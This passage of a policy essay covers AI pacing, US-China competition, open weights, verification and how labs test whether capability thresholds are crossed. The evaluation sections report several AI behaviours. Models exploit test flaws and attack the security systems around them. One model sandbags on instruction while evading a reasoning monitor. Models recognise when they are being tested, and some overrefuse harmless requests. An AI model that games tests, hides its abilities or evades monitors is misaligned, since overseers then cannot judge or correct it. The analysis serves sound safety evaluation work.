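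Even without China, defenders of open weights would still object to slowing down or restricting access, because if only a few companies hold the best models, those companies gain power over everyone else. Altman counts the concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two major risks, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Published weights spread that power and let a hospital or a small software company search its own systems for flaws without a developer's permission.

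The argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China depends on four claims: that the United States has a lead, that China would not slow down too, that the United States would be more careful with powerful AI than China would, and that the United States could not regain a lost lead.

### How much slowing a lead allows

Most estimates put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. Amodei accepts that this limits how much democracies can slow down. In a passage that Zilan Qian quotes, he writes that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

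Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. Over the next 14 months, the Americans make seven months' worth of progress and the Chinese make 14, so the lead is gone. The slowdown has given safety researchers seven extra months, equal to the original lead.

Amodei once hoped for a longer lead. In February 2025, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, that a country two years ahead might use six months of that lead, or a quarter of it, to make its systems safe. A quarter of a seven-month lead is less than two months. Amodei admitted that even the original plan might be futile.

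A company that pauses alone has even less time before rivals catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. So an American company that pauses is likely to lose its place to another American company before a Chinese one catches up. A domestic law could prevent that without any agreement with China.

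Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, replied to Amodei in December 2026 that nobody says how large a lead is enough. People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead it needed to be, none had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better, in which case the demand to get ahead first could block regulation forever.

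Qian also examines the reasons people give for expecting China to catch up suddenly. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computation. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. China's advantage in data is also doubtful, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and laboratories in both countries train largely on the same text. This evidence against a sudden catch-up is more convincing for a slowdown of some months than for the next decade, when China could build many more chips.

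In principle, Qian's question has an answer. The lead must cover the extra time that safety work needs, plus a margin in case the rival is closer than it looks. If a new model needed three more months of testing and the estimated lead could be too high by four months, an estimated lead of seven months would be just enough for one such delay. But nobody knows how long the safety work will take, and a politician who hasn't said how large a lead is enough can always ask for a larger one.

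### Whether China would keep going

How fast Chinese AI advances depends partly on how fast American AI does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. These laboratories train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have shown to work, and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price.

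The article draws on estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. By distilling American models, Chinese laboratories may make up about half of that lead. If American laboratories kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

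Limiting American computing power would shorten the lead more, but perhaps by less than one would expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If those account for 13 months of the lead, halving American developers' computing power would shorten it by about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would probably shrink the lead without ending it.

These figures rest on little evidence, including DeepSeek's published experiments with distillation. Holding models back also does not stop spies from stealing them before release. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, a longer delay would keep a model from American customers while a foreign government used it, unless the developer also improved its security.

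China may not want to race ahead anyway. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* described China's strategy as "fast follow". China would accept models one or two years behind the American ones for about a decade, build up its chip industry, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a government content to follow while it is far behind might change its mind once it could overtake the leader. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is already close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

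### Whether the leader would be careful

There is some evidence that American developers would be more careful than Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind better safety grades than any Chinese company it assessed. But the United States would also have to use its lead for safety, and its government has not promised to do so. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If every month of the lead counts, developers can never take a month for testing, however large the lead becomes.

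Rendall and colleagues add that the builder's nationality matters little if nobody can control what it builds. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could harm both countries, and a race gives each a reason to cut the work that might prevent that harm. Supporters of racing can answer that American researchers still have a better chance of keeping control than Chinese ones. That may be true, but the answer is weaker if the Americans had to hurry to be first.

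### Whether a lost lead is lost for good

Self-improving AI is the best reason to think that a small lead could become permanent. Suppose one country is a month ahead and doubles its pace by automating its AI research first. After a year, it has made 24 months' progress to its rival's 12, so its lead has grown from one month to 13. Some analysts fear that a country far enough ahead could locate its rival's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence.

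Others think the advantage would not last. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. They also cite analysts who expect spies to copy the leader's technology. So far, the evidence favours this view. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier with far less computing power, largely because they can learn from the leader. An American laboratory that fell behind could do the same, unless the new leader kept its best models and methods secret.

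If a lead is only temporary, losing a few months matters less than Trump and Sacks suggest. If it is decisive, pursuing it is also dangerous, because states have sometimes started wars to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues do not predict an attack, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But people who believe a lead would be decisive should expect their rivals to believe it too.

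### Export controls and distillation

One way to slow down without losing the lead is to slow China as well. Export controls are meant to do this by denying Chinese companies the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* summarises two scenarios for 2028 that Anthropic set out in May 2026. In one, the American lead could reach 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls and acted against distillation. By Amodei's reasoning, the United States could then slow down by as much as a year or two. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competitors, whether or not it used the time for safety.

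American export controls on chips have large loopholes. Smugglers move chips through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centres there, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Trump has also been willing to sell China some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, although Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories have responded to the chip shortage by making their models more efficient.

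Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is another loophole. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect people harvesting outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

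Outsiders have not confirmed those figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures. Resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also does little to stop rivals from copying programming skills, because a customer can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A rival can train on those steps and check the code by running it. Programming matters a great deal for cyberattacks and automated AI research, so the protection is weak for two of the dangers that capability thresholds are meant to cover.

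Critics say that controls intensify the race. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Beijing can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components. Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which the United States could not withhold.

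Supporters expect the controls to help with diplomacy. Wiblin thinks they would strengthen America's position if it ever sought a treaty with China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise want to extend the lead to gain time and increase American leverage, while keeping diplomacy open. The controls provide leverage only while China needs American chips. As China's own chips improve, the United States has less to offer in return for restraint, which is a reason to negotiate early.

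### What open weights do to a threshold

Suppose an American developer finds that its new model has crossed a cyber threshold and offers it only to vetted customers. 80,000 Hours expects China to match the most powerful American models about six months later, and most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. If one of them publishes a comparable model, anyone can download it for free and use the capability that the American developer restricted.

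Nobody can undo that release, but a developer that sells access can ban an abusive customer, fix a jailbreak or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

The American company's restraint has therefore gained six months, and how much that time helps depends on the danger. Software companies can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers have an equally good model. Six months would do less good against biological threats, because vaccines and better air filtration take much longer than software fixes to reach a whole population.

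A threshold also becomes harder to maintain as more developers reach it. If five laboratories each had an 80% chance of withholding a dangerous model, and decided independently, all five would withhold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Once one had released its model, the others could claim that their releases added little risk.

The case for open weights is strongest in cybersecurity, where one defender who finds a flaw can help all the software's users. It is weaker for pathogens, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Vetted access can also help defenders, but they may lose it. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models in June, a foreign hospital could have kept using an open-weight model it had already downloaded. Open weights thus protect people from the power of a single company or government, but they also prevent that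 company or government from stopping misuse.

A workable rule would have to apply before a developer publishes a model, while the developer can still change its mind. The developer could also test a version with the refusals removed, since users will probably make one. Chinese developers have shown some willingness to hold back. Ding and Anderson report that these developers scaled back their models' cyber capabilities amid a proposed export ban.

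### What governments have tried

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither government promised to slow down. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress had urged both governments to discuss pacing, arguing that important groups might not take pacing seriously until one of the governments did.

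On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders were also likely to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

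The channel needs its own threshold for which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. An intrusion that caused no damage would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo added that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise it may have no warning to pass on. Even with a good channel, governments would usually warn each other after trouble had begun, whereas a capability threshold is meant to apply earlier.

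On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20, which includes both the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people must be able to control AI systems and notice when they go wrong, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good.

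Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute was highly uncertain, but it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

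The principles do not include a capability threshold or a limit on speed. The institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami meeting, which could be more specific. But Britain hopes to conclude the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. If Amodei was right in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could be less than a year away, the agreement could come too late. Burnham himself said the world could not wait for the summit.

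### What each country could check

An international limit on AI needs inspectors, and AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe. Large training runs are the easiest part to monitor because they need many advanced chips, which few factories can make, and data centres whose buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips, compare them with sales records and measure each site's electricity use.

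Smaller runs are much harder to find. Suppose a country hides 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at full speed, they would need about three years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They would need only about 28 hours for a run of 10²³ operations, which might be enough to distil another model or remove its safeguards. Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the largest runs, but not a ban on altering models that already exist.

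Inspectors who count chips also cannot tell what the chips are doing. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a better algorithm can produce a stronger model with the same chips and electricity. A stolen copy of the weights fits on ordinary storage drives. To check a limit based on capability or log-perplexity, inspectors would need access to unreleased models, and each country would fear that the other's inspectors were spies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI giving employee-level access to a Chinese official, or DeepSeek giving it to an American one.

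Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on technology that would let countries verify an agreement without trusting each other. Until that technology exists, a cap on large training runs would be easier to check than a capability threshold, though it is a poorer measure of danger. Inspectors would still struggle to count China's chips, because smuggled ones do not appear in official export records.

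## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

An inspector with full access to a model would still have to work out what it can do. Every scheme based on capability relies on someone being able to detect a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it.

### From a test to a decision

Evaluators usually start with question sets, which are cheap and easy to repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four that cover the practical laboratory knowledge a novice would lack. In the virology set, each question describes an experiment and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its cutoff at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

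| Question set | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra refuses many biology questions, so its raw score understates its ability. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound, which puts Astra over the line on the third set. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves out refused questions. That method would raise the 63.3% to about 86% (63.3 ÷ 73.3). It would be cleaner to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have not trained to refuse, as OpenAI does in some of its tests of more advanced biology.

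Evaluators also set long practical tasks, because answering questions correctly doesn't show that a model can do the work. For Astra's hardest cyber test, OpenAI's experts gave the model a browser's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are helper copies working in parallel. The experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

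A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is researchers' term for evaluators' efforts to bring out its full ability. Better prompts, more tools, extra training or a longer run can raise the score. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

Someone then has to decide what the results mean without a formula. To judge whether Astra might help an expert design a new pathogen, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction. In one, Astra had to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. It scored 0.40, below OpenAI's cutoff of 0.60. The company set that cutoff after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting one is difficult. Astra fell short on all four tests, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical in biology.

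### What each determination rested on

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun preparing them while its latest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic had not yet determined whether the new model needed the safeguards, but it applied them because it lacked proof that the model was safe without them.

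OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI rated it High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to ailabwatch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests, so a jump in scores probably does not explain the new rating. In August, OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5.

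In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. To test for that level, OpenAI had relied on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string, and on CVE-Bench, which uses known software flaws. OpenAI had retired both tests by September because later models did so well on them.

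OpenAI first treated Astra as possibly Critical in August, also as a precaution. By September it had stronger evidence, because Astra had produced a working attack on a hardened operating system as well as the one on the browser.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, provides a partial check. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its own experts describe success against two. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough, and it chose the stricter rating.

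Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it has placed its recent models above the lower one, CB-1, and below the higher one, CB-2. It reached this judgement for Claude Opus 5 in July (*System Card*, 2026) and later for Opus 5.5. It also placed Mythos 5.2, a stronger model released in November, below CB-2. Part of the evidence on Mythos 5.2 came from specialists who spent 16 hours with it on one of two research scenarios. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that other people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

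Those figures suggest that the model greatly helps experts. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what numbers would have persuaded Anthropic otherwise. Earlier in the year, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, he had complained that Anthropic made CB-2 harder to reach by counting only help that can replace world-leading specialists.

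The most recent determination came on 17 November, when OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2. The company again rated its model Critical in cybersecurity. It also rated the model High in AI self-improvement, the first time it had done so for a model it had offered to outsiders, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a threshold

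Most of these ratings rest on doubt because, as a made-up example shows, passing a question set is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that experts see a 20% chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a weapon. Of the models that can do this, 95% would pass a certain question set. But so would 60% of those that cannot. The chance that the model is dangerous then becomes:

after a fail: (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 3%

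after a pass: (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 28%

A model that fails the question set almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but passing raises the estimated probability that a model has it only from 20% to 28%. Once every leading model passes, the developer can no longer use the question set to rule out the danger in any of them.

A developer that adds safeguards at this point is applying a lower threshold than the one it wrote down. The trigger is the level at which its tests can no longer show that a model is safe, which may be far below the level at which a model is dangerous. This is sensible when the harm could be enormous and the safeguards have few drawbacks. But safeguards can also block harmless requests. Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless biology requests in OpenAI's test, twice its predecessor's rate.

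The rating also becomes less informative, because a model that barely worried its developer and one that could plainly help a terrorist would both be rated High. The developer can reverse the rating by finding better evidence that the model is harmless. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its view of Astra. The company would be right to follow such evidence, but any company under commercial pressure has more reason to look for tests that lower a rating than for ones that raise it.

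### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct public evidence on biology, a randomised trial run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and each was given up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

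The tasks followed the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was whether a participant could grow human cells, assemble two pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain even that gap (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

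In the participants' chat logs, the models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a novice could not spot these errors. This may be why AI did not help more. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial did not rule out uplift from the models. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, raising that chance to 90% would take roughly 900 people. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a modest hindrance to a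 substantial benefit, but make a fivefold increase very unlikely.

Claude Opus 4 was available to the AI group from the first day, so the trial partly tested the model that had led Anthropic to activate ASL-3 a month earlier. The trial found no large uplift, but it was too small to show that the safeguards were unnecessary. It left out obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, so it is a poor guide to a terrorist's chance of success. It also did not cover experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

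This kind of evidence also takes a long time to produce. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that waited for such evidence before adding safeguards would be relying on results about models it had already replaced.

### A simulated network with 32 steps

Cyber evaluators can work faster, since they can copy a simulated network and have models attack it as often as they like. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. No model had completed all the steps before 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6.

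A jump from never to most of the time looks like a sudden leap in ability, but steady improvement can produce the same pattern. If every step is equally hard and a model must succeed at all 32, then:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

This simple calculation implies that GPT-5.5 succeeded at about 95% of steps and Mythos Preview at about 98%. Some steps are much harder than others, though, and a model may get stuck at the same one every time. Even so, a developer who wants early warning should count completed steps as well as finished attacks, because a model that succeeds at 90% of steps almost never finishes but may be only one generation away from finishing regularly.

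A simulation can also make attacks look easier than they are, especially if nobody plays the security staff who would notice an intruder. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 9 of the company's 10 long attack scenarios at least once but broke into none of the fully hardened real targets. Success in a simulated network is good evidence that a model can plan and persist through a long attack, but weaker evidence that it could break into a well-defended bank.

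### How much AI speeds up AI research

Automated research is harder to test for, because the danger depends on how fast a whole company advances. OpenAI starts by testing individual skills. It gave Astra 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra solved 78% of them. OpenAI judged that this and the other results were below its High level, but 11 weeks later it rated GPT-6.2 High.

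Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although it used its own models to make the ratings. An increase this large need not mean much faster progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74% as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

Anthropic's threshold is crossed when the speed of progress doubles and AI is a plausible and substantial cause. One way to test for the doubling is to plot a capability index over time, choose a date when the trend seems to change, and compare the slopes before and after it. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's evaluation, reports that the later slope for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on the date chosen, so the result can fall on either side of the threshold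 of 2.

Anthropic decided that AI had not caused the acceleration. It traced the gains to discoveries by its human researchers and found that early claims of large contributions by AI did not hold up. AI had made its staff about four times as productive, but Anthropic repeated its argument that progress need not rise in proportion to effort. It also pointed out that the trend reflects the help of earlier models, because the newest one has not yet had time to affect it. This delay makes the test a poor early warning, since the company will have been using a model for months before its effect shows up in the trend.

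In November, METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3, which intensified the dispute. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected that the company could not be confident of this so soon after METR's report. METR's figure refers to a newer internal model, which favours Anthropic's position, though Mowshowitz considers the two models fairly close in ability.

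An estimate of 1.9 with an upper end of 3 does not rule out a doubling. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because of similar doubt, but here it treated the threshold as not crossed. In the same month, OpenAI gave its own model a High rating for self-improvement. The two companies' levels are not equivalent, so both decisions could be correct, but a regulator asking whether AI research had become dangerously automated would have received two different answers.

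### Cheating, recognised tests and hidden reasoning

A test stops being useful once models reach the top of its scale. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting, so that benchmark cannot show whether the next model is better. Astra also appears to have known some of the flaws from training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from the following year and used that. By late 2025, models had likewise mastered most of Anthropic's tests of research ability, so the company relied heavily on a survey of its own staff.

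Models also exploit flaws in tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick the working proteins from a group of five without being told how many worked. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one did from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

Cheating can change a headline result, as it has for METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten one-hour tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 80% if the evaluator accepts the cheating, 50% if the evaluator counts it as failure, and 71% if the evaluator discards those three runs. The model's horizon would be about an hour if cheating counts as failure, but could be well over an hour under the other two rules. METR did not regard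 its June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. Some models cheat much more often than others. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, the share of cases in which a model gamed its score ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, mainly distorts tests of behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions, increased modestly (Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look slightly safer than it was.

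The same doubt applies to a good result for Astra. OpenAI set hacking tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, but OpenAI later added that readers should weigh this result against its findings on evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

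For a capability threshold, the more direct threat is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The company then checked whether another AI system could detect this by reading Astra's written reasoning. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

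Astra did this only on instruction, and there is no evidence that it has sandbagged a real evaluation. When OpenAI told it that a monitor was present but did not ask it to hide anything, it hid nothing. It also could not conceal long mathematical work that it had to write out. But models can do a growing amount of thinking without writing anything down. Using competition mathematics problems, the UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. The institute also found Astra's written reasoning more compressed and sometimes unclear.

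### Safety margins, outside testers and safety cases

Developers' safety margins have to cover any capabilities the evaluators failed to elicit, plus any progress before the next round of tests. That progress can be large. OpenAI built 22 challenges modelled on the software that helps isolate its internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol broke 1 of them and Astra, one generation later, broke 10, which would have used up a margin that looked comfortable with Sol.

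Another weakness is that the developer grades its own work, which outside testing addresses. SecureBio and Irregular both tested Astra before release and published results that were less flattering to OpenAI's methods or less clear-cut than OpenAI's own. SecureBio found that one version of Astra gave the best answer it had yet seen to a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, though its experts doubted that the answer would work in practice. But outside testers depend on the access they get. The UK institute had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing whether the model evades monitoring during long tasks. Summaries of the model's reasoning were also missing from up to 80% of some long cyber runs. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, which could give outsiders more time and better records.

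A safety case combines several arguments, so it relies less on any single test. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues in stages that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, that severe unknown misbehaviour is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it were wrong. If three such arguments each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail in only one case in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

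The three arguments are unlikely to be independent, however. A model that recognised tests and hid its abilities could mislead the evaluators about what it can do, how it behaves and whether the monitors would catch it. If one cause could defeat all three, the chance of failure might be close to 10%. Anthropic lists undetected evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

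## Why several developers reach similar scale and capability at about the same time

A developer's tests cover only its own model, but a rival's model often reaches the same level within months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever seen, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

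There is much better evidence that the leading developers' models end up with similar abilities than that their training runs use similar amounts of computation. Some developers have matched a rival's model with a far smaller training run. People often combine the two claims when they explain the similar timing by saying that the leading developers all work at the same scale.

### How similar the training runs are

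Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, has identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The early ones used similar amounts of compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-2, all from 2023 and 2024, each took between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The range then widened. The table below combines Epoch's compute estimates with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmark results into one score.

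| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 138 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | April 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
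| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

On these figures, xAI used about 15 times as much compute for Grok 4 as Anthropic did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 120 times as much as DeepSeek did for V3.2.

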